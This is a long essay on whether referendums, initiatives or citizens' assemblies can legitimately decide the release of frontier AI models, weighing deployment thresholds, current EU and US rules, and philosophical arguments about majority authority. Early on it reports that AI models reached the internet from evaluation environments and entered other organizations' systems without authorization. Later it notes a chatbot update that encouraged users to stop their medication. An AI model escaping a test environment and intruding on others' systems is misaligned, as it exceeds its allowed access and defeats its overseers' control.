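# Can direct democracy legitimately decide the deployment of frontier AI?

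## What would voters be deciding if AI deployment went to a vote?

Direct democracy lets citizens decide questions of law or policy themselves, instead of leaving them to elected representatives. Its best-known form is the referendum, which voters have used to decide on divorce, nuclear power and membership of the European Union. Some campaigners, columnists and political theorists now want the public to have a direct say over frontier AI as well. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can write, program and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

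No national electorate is known to have voted on whether a company may release an AI model. *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025) notes that there were also few if any such votes on electricity, the personal computer or nuclear energy. This understates the record on nuclear energy, since Austria, Sweden, Italy and Switzerland all held national votes on it. Those votes are among the nearest precedents, but how near they are depends on what an AI vote would decide.

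### Three ways to deploy a model

A model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Deployment means putting the model to use, which a company can do in three ways. It can use the model internally for its own research and programming. It can sell access over the internet while keeping the weights on machines it controls. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download.

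Publishing a model's weights is the only one of the three forms of deployment that can't be reversed. A company that runs a model in-house or as a service can add filters, cut off a user or switch the model off, and a regulator can order it to. Once the weights are public, people in many countries have copies, which they can run without the developer's knowledge and retrain to remove the safeguards. The developer can delete only its own copy. The other two forms are reversible only as long as nobody steals the weights. Voters who regret allowing a paid service can vote again to stop it, but a second vote can't recall a model that has already been published.

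Recalling a model does not undo what it has already done, though, and harm can begin before any customer sees the model. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four cases, reported by Anthropic, in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and entered other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar testing incidents. A ballot question about "release" would not cover what happens during testing.

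Existing law partly shares this gap. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by the privacy association IAPP, explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, goes somewhat further by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

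### What a threshold would measure

To make a rule that lasts, voters would have to decide on a deployment threshold, which is a level of computing power, dangerous capability or estimated risk beyond which a company may not deploy a model, or may do so only under set conditions. Voters could in principle decide on one named model instead, but newer models would replace it within months.

Computing power is the easiest to measure. Training takes a countable number of arithmetic operations, and a developer knows roughly how many before it starts. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (ten trillion trillion) is presumed to have the "high-impact capabilities" that put it in the class of models with systemic risk. The European Commission explains this as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time. A provider can challenge the presumption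 by trying to show from the model's capabilities that it poses no such risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. The Commission can also designate models itself. SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the strictest European rules but not the Californian ones. Crossing either threshold brings duties, such as assessing risks in Europe and publishing safety information in California, but does not stop a release.

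Dangerous capability is closer to what people worry about. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety policy, defined several levels of dangerous capability. A model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI undertook not to deploy such a model until its safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. The company itself judges whether a model has reached that level and whether the safeguards are sufficient. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

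The US government has a capability threshold too. An executive order of June 2, 2026 directed a group of agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' skill at cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), points out that this puts the decision outside the civilian bodies that normally set technical standards. The threshold is a poor candidate for a ballot because voters could not find out what they were approving, though secrecy may well be sensible for a test of hacking skill.

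Estimated risk is someone's judgment of the probability that deploying a model leads to harm of a given size. It is presumably what people ultimately care about, but nobody can measure it directly. The closest current example of a rule based on estimated risk is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission. Signatories must set out in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and may go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. The Code sets no numerical limit on risk. California's SB 1047 would have written a risk test into law by barring developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

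The more measurable a threshold is, the less it has to do with danger. Officials can check whether a model exceeds a limit of 10²⁵ operations, but people who vote for that limit may later discover that a smaller model was the dangerous one. If they vote instead for a limit of, say, one chance in a million of a mass-casualty event, they express a real preference about risk but must then trust whoever estimates it.

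### Who decides in late 2026

Companies decide most AI releases themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but withheld it from the public, saying it was too great a threat to cybersecurity. That was a private decision, even if it was the right one. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, in the newsletter Binary Breakaway (2026), traces the June executive order back to the Mythos announcement.

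The European Union has the strongest public powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information, test a model, and require its provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines run up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A 2026 amendment postponed the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, but the powers over general-purpose models took effect on time. The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and where these affected the EU.

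These are all powers to intervene, and a company needs no permit before it releases a model in Europe. Much of the system relies on what companies report about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes an open letter asking the EU to build the capacity to verify those reports, including figures on computing power. If voters approved a compute threshold, regulators would immediately face the same problem of verifying companies' figures.

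No US federal agency licenses AI models. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, is mainly a transparency law, and New York has also passed legislation on frontier models. In June, the law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws. Trump's June executive order created a voluntary framework under which a developer may show a covered model to the government for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Officials finalized the framework in August, but the White House had not published it as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On September 9, a coalition of advocacy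 groups wrote to the president to ask for its release.

Then came the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official name for all AI.) The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. They committed themselves to four layers of control:

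- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which oversees the rest.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the pact "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". In early December the companies accepted deadlines of December 31 for an outside auditor and January 31, 2027, for minimum internal standards for technical controls. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.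 None of the four layers sets a level at which a company must hold a model back. An American vote on a deployment threshold would therefore have almost no existing law to fit around, whereas a European vote would have to fit around a regulator that already has a threshold and the power to recall a model.

### The instruments

A referendum is a vote of the whole electorate on a question of policy or law. The government must carry out the result of a binding referendum but may legally ignore an advisory one, though this is often hard in practice. Britain's 2016 vote on leaving the EU was advisory. A binding vote on AI would need a text precise enough for a court to apply to a particular model, while a general principle would be enough for an advisory vote.

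In a popular initiative, citizens write a proposal and collect signatures to put it to a vote. Klaus and colleagues describe the procedure in California, where most of the largest AI companies are based. The proponents ask the state for an official title and summary, then have six months to collect the signatures of 546,651 registered voters. If they succeed, the measure goes on the ballot, where a simple majority makes it law. Of the 2,152 initiatives proposed since the process began in 1911, 401 reached the ballot and about 35 percent of those passed, so roughly one in fifteen proposals became law.

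Companies can also use citizens' initiatives to propose the wording of rules that would bind them. In late 2025 OpenAI filed a California initiative on safety controls for AI companion chatbots, competing with an earlier one from the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media. Neither concerned the release of frontier models. If both had passed, the one with the larger majority would have become law. The state also lets proponents withdraw a measure before the election if they reach a compromise with the legislature, so they can use an initiative as a bargaining threat without anyone voting on it.

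A plebiscite, in the narrow sense, is a vote that those in power call at their own discretion and on a question they choose. Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte held one in December 1851 to get the French to approve the coup he had just carried out. Even without a coup, a government with a large stake in its national AI industry could time and word a vote on AI deployment to get the answer it wanted.

Most people take no part in a citizens' assembly. The organizers choose a group by lot to mirror the population, typically a few dozen to a few hundred people. The members hear evidence, question experts, deliberate over several days or weekends and make recommendations. Smaller versions are often called citizens' juries. An assembly normally cannot enact anything, so its recommendations take effect only if a parliament or a referendum adopts them. An assembly might also draft the question that voters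 later answer in a referendum.

### Who has asked for public consent

The most prominent demand came in October 2025, in a statement from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The statement, which tens of thousands of people eventually signed, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. According to *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the prohibition should stay until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in".

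Both conditions are necessary, so neither scientists nor the public could lift the ban alone. The statement concerns development, an earlier stage than deployment. It also does not specify whether buy-in would mean a poll, an act of a legislature, or a majority in every country. The organizers' own polling, which the blogger Zvi cites in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, found that 64 percent agreed with the statement and 5 percent favored the status quo. That margin is large, but respondents answered without a campaign on either side, and their answers had no legal consequence.

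Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford who has helped to design citizens' assemblies, proposes a more detailed plan in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, a 2026 essay for the magazine Noema. She objects that a statement signed in July by more than 200 economists and AI researchers called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act, but included the public only as a beneficiary. Her plan has three tiers. In the first, which could take a matter of months, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what the technology should do and what it should never do. In the second, people would deliberate with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators. The third would consist of local and national citizens' assemblies, "ideally combined with referenda where possible", and a concluding global assembly.

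Landemore acknowledges several weaknesses in her proposal. People who use chatbots are not a fair sample of humanity, and the models that summarize their answers have slanted values. She cites a comparison by The Economist of 25 models with the World Values Survey, in which some models were more secular or more individualist than any society on Earth. The companies that would run the first tier are also the ones whose conduct is at issue, so she wants the United Nations to convene the last tier. The result would bind governments only through reputation and precedent, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. People could cite it against a company but could not use it to block a release.

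Companies have already tried consultation on a smaller scale. According to Landemore, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project gathered principles for a model from about 1,000 Americans in 2023, and Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in 2022 to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, adds examples from public bodies and civic groups, including an assembly on AI in Snohomish and panels in Utah. Rose, who formerly worked on such programs at Meta, wants the public to define values and priorities while experts handle the implementation. This division of labor is attractive but hard to apply to compute thresholds. The seemingly technical choice between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations also determines how many models escape scrutiny, which is partly a question of how much risk people will accept.

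Outright calls for a referendum are rarer. Steven Boykey Sidley made one in a February 2026 column for the *Crossed Wires* series in South Africa's Daily Maverick. He quotes the technology critic Tristan Harris, who says that leaders of the top AI companies privately put the chance of human extinction at 20 percent and are willing to take that bet without having asked anyone. The figure is Harris's report of other people's beliefs, so it should carry little weight as an estimate, but his complaint about consent would apply even to a much smaller risk. Sidley concludes that AI should go to a vote but admits that he has "no idea what you would even ask on the ballot paper."

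### Four yardsticks for a good decision

Legitimacy is what gives people who disagree with a decision a reason to accept it. What could give a majority that authority over a risk to everyone is a question for political philosophy. A legitimate decision can still be a mistake, so whether the public judged well is a separate question. There are at least four ways to assess the public's judgment, and they can give different answers for the same vote.

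One test of voters' judgment is whether it agrees with the best evidence of the time. If most specialists held that a technology was safe and voters rejected it as dangerous, that counts against the voters, even if later evidence supported them. The test works for matters of fact on which specialists broadly agree. It works less well for frontier AI, because specialists disagree widely about the size of the risk. It also cannot determine how much danger a given benefit is worth.

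Another way to judge a vote is by its result in hindsight. One advantage is that the older votes on nuclear power and gene technology have had decades to play out. But results depend partly on luck. If a country votes to permit a model that carries a one-in-ten chance of disaster, nine times out of ten no disaster happens and the voters look wise. Also, no one can observe what would have happened if the vote had gone the other way.

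A third standard is whether people vote as they would if they were well informed. It takes their values as given and tests only whether ignorance changed their choice. Researchers can approximate it by polling a random group before and after it hears evidence, or by comparing voters who know a lot about an issue with otherwise similar voters who know little. The polling results depend heavily on who selects the evidence and on whether the group that heard it still resembles the population that did not.

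The last is stability, meaning whether the decision still stands some years later and whether voters would still support it. Companies and regulators cannot plan around a rule that changes every two years. But a decision can last because it is hard to repeal or because people have stopped paying attention, and a reversal may be the right response to new facts. These caveats matter more than usual for AI. If a compute limit from a 2027 referendum were still in force unchanged in 2037, neglect would be the most likely explanation.

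## What could give a majority the authority to accept or refuse a risk for everyone?

If 55 percent of voters approve the release of an AI model and the other 45 percent believe it could kill them, both groups have to live with the model. Philosophers have offered several reasons why the 45 percent should accept such a result. The vote may have treated everyone as equals, it may count as the public's consent, or it may be more likely than other methods to produce a good decision. One of these reasons could apply to a vote on frontier AI even if the others don't.

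### Equal votes

In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Thomas Christiano (2011) summarizes one of the most developed versions of the fairness argument. He starts from the idea that a political society exists to establish justice through law, and that justice means advancing everyone's interests equally. People disagree about what this requires, and each has an interest in having their judgment respected. A society must therefore treat people as equals in a way they can see for themselves, not just according to some expert's theory. Christiano calls this public equality. Even when people disagree about a policy, they can still see that they each had an equal say in choosing it.

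When everyone has an equal vote, anyone who overrides the result puts their own judgment above everyone else's. Viehoff (2014), in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, imagines a citizen who asks why she ought to obey a law. He argues that she should because everyone had an equal say in making it, and disobeying would fail to respect their equality. This argument doesn't require the majority to be right, so someone who is sure that a model is dangerous can accept losing the vote without changing her mind.

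Christiano thinks a majority's decision has no authority at all, however many people supported it, when the majority knowingly violates the core of democratic or liberal rights, such as the vote, freedom of expression and privacy. For example, he thinks a court could rightly overturn a law if a legislature used it to bar one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. A referendum that ordered AI companies to publish their users' private conversations would lack authority for the same reason.

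It is harder to tell whether a referendum that permits a risky model exceeds the majority's authority. Christiano's list of rights does not include freedom from risk, although a large enough catastrophe would end all the rights that are on it. Many ordinary laws also expose people to some risk of death, but few people would say that a higher speed limit is invalid for that reason. His theory sets no threshold at which a risk becomes a violation of rights.

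He also thinks equal votes are especially suitable where people have roughly equal stakes, as he believes they do in many modern states, because so much of everyone's life depends on the same laws, courts and schools. People's stakes in avoiding human extinction are about as equal as stakes could be, even if the young would lose more years than the old. Their stakes in AI's effects on employment are less equal, since the same model may put a translator out of work and make a retired shareholder richer. The fairness argument is therefore stronger for a vote on catastrophic risk than for one on employment. It is weaker for both if many affected people live abroad and have no vote.

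In *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, the political philosopher David Estlund doubts that fairness can be the whole explanation. He points out that nothing is fairer than flipping a coin, yet hardly anyone would settle an important political question that way. He infers that people value votes partly because they expect voters' opinions to contain some intelligence. Christiano could reasonably answer that a vote, unlike a coin flip, gives equal weight to everyone's judgment. But it is hard to see why people's judgments would deserve this respect if they had no tendency to be right.

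### Can a majority consent for everyone?

A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult without permission, no matter how much the operation would help. Estlund (2009) notes in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that a doctor's right to treat us comes mainly from our consent, not from the doctor's expertise. Tristan Harris's complaint that AI leaders are betting everyone's lives without asking rests on the same principle.

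Medical consent is individual, however. If 60 of the 100 patients on a ward agree to try an experimental drug, the hospital can't give it to the other 40. A referendum approving a dangerous model would impose the risk on people who voted against it, so the majority's approval isn't the minority's consent in the ordinary sense. A bigger majority doesn't solve the problem, because in a country with 100 million voters, 95 percent approval still leaves five million people who said no.

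Requiring everyone's agreement would be unworkable because a single objector could block any AI model, dam or airport. This rule would also treat doing nothing as harmless. If a model would have sped up the search for a cure, blocking it exposes patients to a danger they never accepted.

Many people think it takes more to justify exposing someone to a new danger than to justify withholding a new benefit. If they are right, a majority has a stronger claim to refuse a risk for everyone than to accept one. That would be a reason to require more than a bare majority to permit a risk, though patients waiting for a cure might fairly object that this rule gives their lives less weight.

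Estlund offers a substitute for actual consent. He accepts that most people never agreed to their government's authority, and that nobody can consent without intending to. But he argues that if it would have been morally wrong to refuse that authority had someone asked you to accept it, you are bound as if you had agreed, since you shouldn't be able to escape a duty by behaving badly. His example is a society without public criminal courts, in which a group devises a decent jury system. He thinks it would be wrong to refuse the system's authority, and he makes a similar case for democratic lawmaking.

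This idea is more convincing for voting in general than for a vote to permit a dangerous model. Estlund applies it only to authority, not to coercion or "other invasive actions", and exposing people to a serious chance of death looks a lot like an invasive action. A defender could reply that voters only make a rule and that the company imposes the risk, but this reply is weak if the voters know what the company will do next.

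People can also withdraw their consent. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) argue that a government needs the consent of the governed for as long as it holds power, and that the public needs a similar way to object to AI systems already in use. They propose standing systems in which people report bad experiences with a model and an administrator looks for patterns.

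In April 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model. Users complained that it encouraged people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories, and OpenAI reversed the update after about a week. Users had found a failure that the company had missed, but OpenAI alone decided whether to act on it. Unlike that update, publishing a model's weights can't be reversed. If consent counts only when people can withdraw it, no referendum can provide consent to publishing weights.

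### Are many voters likely to be right?

Hélène Landemore, who proposed the three-tier plan for public deliberation on AI, is a leading defender of the competence argument. In her 2013 book *Democratic Reason*, she argues that a large and diverse group can reason better than a few very able people because its members approach a problem from different angles. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman et al., 2025) cites her work among the standard justifications for democracy. Much of the benefit she describes comes from people exchanging arguments, so her case applies more directly to a citizens' assembly than to a referendum in which many voters never discuss the question.

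Estlund asks for less. He thinks a legitimate procedure must be fair, do better than chance, and be the best such procedure that can be justified in terms acceptable to all reasonable citizens. He compares it with a jury trial. A jailer may not free a convict because he disagrees with the verdict, and a vigilante may not punish someone the jury acquitted. They would have little reason to obey a jury that drew lots. The verdict binds them even if it is wrong, but only because trials, with their evidence and cross-examination, tend to reach the right result.

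This also changes what the losing side owes after a vote. Rousseau thought people who lose a properly conducted vote should conclude they were mistaken about the common good. Estlund rejects this because he thinks nobody should have to surrender their moral judgment to a majority or an expert. An AI researcher who loses a referendum on deploying a model could still believe and say that the model is dangerous, while accepting a duty to obey the law.

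Doing better than chance may seem a low bar, and a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 seems to show that a large electorate would clear it easily. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and an odd number N of people vote on it. Each voter is right with the same probability q, independently of the others, and the majority decides. The probability P that the majority is right, as given in *When the crowd gets it wrong*, is

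P = Σ C(N, k) · qᵏ · (1 − q)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over every whole number k from just above N/2 up to N.

Each term is the probability that exactly k voters are right, and C(N, k) is the number of ways to pick those k voters from the N. As the electorate grows, the share of correct votes tends toward q, so P rises toward 1 if q is above one half. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* points out that P falls toward zero if q is below one half.

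If 1,001 voters are each right 51 percent of the time, the majority is right about 74 percent of the time. The average number of correct votes is about 510.5, only ten more than half, and the actual number typically differs from that average by about 16. If each voter is right 49 percent of the time, the majority is right only about 26 percent of the time. Estlund uses nearly the same example, with 1,000 voters at 51 percent, and calls the majority almost certain to be right. That is too generous, since reaching even 98 percent takes about 10,000 voters.

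| Number of voters | Each right 51% of the time | Each right 49% of the time | 40% follow a shared cue, the rest are right 51% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 58% | 42% | 60% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 26% | 60% |
| 10,001 | 98% | 2% | 60% |
| 100,001 | almost 100% | almost 0% | 60% |

In the last column, voters are no longer all independent. Some follow a cue, which is a recommendation from a source such as a party or a scientist that they use instead of studying the question. Suppose that 40 percent of voters follow the same cue, which is right 60 percent of the time, while the rest decide independently and are right 51 percent of the time. The correct answer then gets about 71 percent of the vote when the cue is right (40 percent from the followers and 31 percent from the independent voters, who are 51 percent of the remaining 60), but only the 31 percent when the cue is wrong. The majority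 always follows the cue, so it is right 60 percent of the time, whether a hundred or a hundred million people vote.

A shared cue can decide a vote even when far fewer than 40 percent of voters follow it. *The wisdom of stalemates* models group decisions with one shared and one independent source of information, and gives the condition under which large majorities stop being wise. If independent voters are right 51 percent of the time, the shared cue decides the result in a very large electorate once about 2 percent of voters follow it. If 40 percent follow it, the others can outvote a wrong cue only if they are right more than 83 percent of the time.

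Real voters are never fully independent, even if they vote in secret and never talk to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that they share evidence, concepts and other influences, so they tend to be right or wrong together. One mistaken but widely reported estimate of AI risk could mislead millions of people at once. *Jury Theorems* still defends the claim that larger groups tend to decide better than smaller ones, though it rejects the stronger claim that huge electorates are infallible.

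Estlund doesn't rely on the theorem either. He notes that people with systematically mistaken views can easily do worse than chance, as racist voters would on questions about race. Voters might systematically overestimate an AI model's risks because of films about killer robots, or underestimate them because a similar model helps them with their email.

A large turnout is therefore no evidence that a decision is correct. In the example above, if the cue were right 90 percent of the time, the electorate would be too, so the electorate's accuracy depends largely on how often the sources voters follow are right.

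### Uninformed voters

The political philosopher Jason Brennan thinks voters' ignorance undermines their right to decide. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he argues that citizens have a right to competent government, much as a defendant has a right to a jury that pays attention to the evidence. A single vote almost never changes the result, so voters have little reason to inform themselves, and their mistakes affect everyone. He considers several forms of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, such as giving better-informed citizens extra votes or letting a council of them veto laws but not make them.

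It seems Brennan could easily object to a referendum on a compute threshold, since few voters could explain what 10²⁵ operations are or why the number matters. Estlund's main reply is that knowing better doesn't by itself give anyone the right to rule. He calls the opposite assumption the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" People who reasonably doubt someone's expertise need a justification for that person's authority that they could accept. Much of the dispute about AI is over who the experts are. A knowledge test for voters would favor people who work at AI companies, who also have the most money at stake.

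Estlund adds that people who do badly on quizzes can still decide well. Parents, he says, also score poorly on pollsters' questions about important matters in raising healthy and educated children. The comparison is less reassuring than he suggests, because parents see the results of many of their mistakes and have strong reasons to correct them, while voters in an AI referendum might wait years for any feedback. Estlund also concedes that an electorate of mostly selfish, uninformed voters would lack the qualities on which his theory bases democratic authority. His dispute with Brennan is therefore partly about how well voters judge, and past referendums provide some evidence about that.

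Sean Donahue gives a different reply in *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy*, which Stone summarizes. Donahue accepts that the common objections to epistocracy may not apply to rule by AI systems, but argues that it would deny peoples the opportunity for collective moral achievement. This is a reason to let people decide even if they would decide no better than a machine, but it is much less persuasive if they would decide much worse and a mistake would be catastrophic.

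### The case against democratizing AI

Johannes Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes calls to involve more people more deeply in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment, but he does not claim that voters are incompetent. He argues that such participation is redundant because it overlaps with existing institutions, and that it requires so many resources that it creates injustices of its own. He also considers it morally shortsighted and the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate it.

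Himmelreich's most basic objection is that AI doesn't need to be legitimated through democratic participation. *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) sets out his reasoning. Participation is expensive, takes time and may lead to worse decisions, so it needs a justification. That justification could be coercion, pervasive effects on people's lives or their involvement in a shared system of cooperation. Himmelreich argues that AI adds none of these. In his view, AI is coercive only where institutions such as courts already were, and the pervasive effects come from the underlying structures of society.

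Maas and Moreno Inglés agree that participation is burdensome but reject his claims about coercion and pervasive effects. They argue that people in modern societies can't opt out of AI, because medicine, finance and the courts depend on it, and the technology can't be separated from the society that uses it. Their notion of coercion is rather broad, since people can't opt out of electricity either.

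Himmelreich's claim that AI has no pervasive effects of its own was published in January 2022, before ChatGPT, and is hard to apply to a model like Mythos, which its developer considered too dangerous to release. A law against deploying models above a threshold would also be coercive, because the state would enforce it against companies. By Himmelreich's own standard, such a law needs democratic legitimation, though either a referendum or an elected legislature could provide it.

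The redundancy objection is stronger in the European Union than in the United States. The EU's AI Office can already restrict or recall a model, so a referendum might duplicate or contradict its work. The United States has no federal licensing system to duplicate. Himmelreich himself proposes making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, which assumes there is an agency with power over AI models.

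Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, warn against dismissing the idea of democratizing AI too early, and note that people still disagree about what it means. People in AI often use the phrase to mean making the technology widely available. In that sense, a company can democratize a model by publishing its weights, even if the public had no say in whether to publish them.

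### Risk is a question of fact, acceptable risk a question of value

Rose's division of labor between the public and experts is a common answer to worries about voters' ignorance. *The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes giving residents power over the objectives, constraints and acceptable risks of AI in public spaces, with experts working within those limits. The probability that a frontier model will help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack is a question of fact, but whether faster medical research is worth that risk is a question of value, on which a computer science degree gives nobody special authority.

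The arguments for majority rule don't apply equally well to questions of fact and questions of value. The jury theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer. The size of a risk has one, even if nobody knows it, but whether questions of value do is more controversial. Estlund thinks some do, because some policies are unjust whatever anyone believes, but even then it is very hard to check how often voters get them right. The fairness argument works better for questions of value. It would be odd to decide the size of a risk by equal votes just because people disagree about it, but much less odd to decide how much danger a community will live with that way.

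In practice the two kinds of question are hard to separate. To estimate a model's risk, experts must first decide what counts as harm, and whether to include lost jobs or the concentration of political power along with deaths. They must also decide whether it is worse to stop a safe model or to miss a dangerous one. An evaluator who would rather stop ten safe models than miss one dangerous one will set a stricter test than a colleague with the opposite preference, even if they agree on the evidence. Voters also need facts to apply their values, since someone may accept a one-in-a-million chance of disaster in return for cheaper medicine but reject a one-in-a-hundred chance.

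A yes-or-no ballot mixes fact and value even further. Estlund describes a puzzle about a university committee that must judge a candidate on both teaching and research, and it carries over easily to AI. Suppose people think a model should be released only if its risk is below a certain limit and its benefits justify that much risk. Voters split into three equal groups:

- one thinks the risk is below the limit but the benefits are too small
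- one thinks the benefits are large enough but the risk is above the limit
- one thinks the model passes on both counts.

Two-thirds of voters could think the risk is below the limit, and two-thirds could think the benefits are large enough, while only one-third believe both. In a single vote on release, two-thirds would then vote against it. If the government asked about risk and benefits separately, both answers would favor release. Whoever chooses whether to split the question therefore determines the outcome.

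Estlund argues that this kind of inconsistency isn't a problem, because a procedure can produce good decisions without the group having a single coherent opinion. That may be enough for a decision on one model, but a regulator who has to apply the result to the next model needs to know why people voted no. Better safeguards would address the objections of voters who feared the risk, but not of those who saw too little benefit.

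The division of labor therefore works best if voters set a general limit on acceptable risk before anyone knows which model it will affect. A vote on a particular model makes everyone judge how much risk is acceptable and how risky that model is at the same time.

### Do the losers accept the result?

These arguments are about whether a minority ought to accept defeat. Political scientists call it losers' consent when the losing side does accept a decision as legitimate. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested a way to increase it. They had 181 people in the United States vote online on three proposals about work, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, and arranged for every participant to lose every vote.

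An AI system first interviewed about half of the participants for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. Independently of this, about half saw a map of other participants' predicted positions and could hear recordings of them describing their experiences. The map had large effects on trust in the decisions, which rose by 0.71 standard deviations, and on understanding of how the group had reached them, which rose by 0.77. Willingness to abide by the decisions rose by only 0.34, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64, so the true effect may be tiny. Support for the policies barely changed, so people seem to have trusted the decisions more without being persuaded by them.

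The interview made participants feel more heard but didn't significantly increase their trust. It also weakened the effect of the map, which raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations among people who had given an interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people may have felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. If that is right, a government that consults people at length about AI and then decides against them could make them angrier.

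The experiment also gives a reason to be cautious about using trust as a measure of legitimacy, because the map raised trust in a result that the researchers had fixed. They had also chosen the profiles on each participant's map to match the defeat. One participant suspected that the percentages were not real, but came to believe that the profiles were genuine after hearing their own recording.

Losing a mock vote on the minimum wage is also a mild defeat. Even after a real vote, the losers could campaign to reverse the law. People who lose a vote on publishing a model that they think could kill their children have to accept much more, and they can't reverse the publication later.

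### Boards and regulators

If the public doesn't vote on whether to deploy a model, a company's management and board of directors usually decide. By the standard of fairness, a board has no authority over the public, because shareholders normally elect it, with votes in proportion to their shares. The company's customers have agreed to its terms of service, but a hospital patient whose records someone steals with the model's help hasn't agreed to anything.

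The board's best claim to authority is competence, because the company's staff know more about the model than anyone outside. But the board also has a financial interest in release, and Estlund's question about what makes an expert the boss applies to it. Anthropic needed no public authority to withhold Mythos, since a company may generally keep its own product off the market. However, owning a model is not enough to justify releasing it if it is dangerous to bystanders.

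Companies can try to gain legitimacy by consulting the public. *Power to the People?* (2022) argues that participation organized by private actors can't replace democratic politics, especially on matters of significant public concern. Ovadya and colleagues are more hopeful about such participation if companies give up power. Their scale starts at level 0, where an organization decides alone. At level 1 the public only advises it. At level 2 the public's decision takes effect unless the organization amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance, and at level 3 the organization can't veto it. At level 4 a binding process starts automatically whenever a set condition is met, and at level 5 the public also controls when and how such processes take place.

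An advisory referendum is legally at level 1 and a binding one at level 3. A law requiring a vote whenever a company wanted to deploy a model above a threshold would be at level 4. Ovadya and colleagues caution against moving up the scale with a poor process, such as one that leaves participants uninformed, because it would bind everyone to a bad decision.

A regulator is fairer than a board because its powers come from a legislature that citizens elect with equal votes. It can also hire specialists and demand information that voters will never see. It has no advantage over a majority vote on consent, since people who oppose a model face the same danger whichever allows it.

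Regulators can also ignore the public while appearing to listen. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) argues that participation in AI governance has become very good at documenting what communities want without letting those wishes constrain institutions. An agency could hold hearings on a deployment threshold and then adopt the one it had already chosen. A useful test of whether the hearings gave the public any influence is whether any answer from the public could have changed the threshold.

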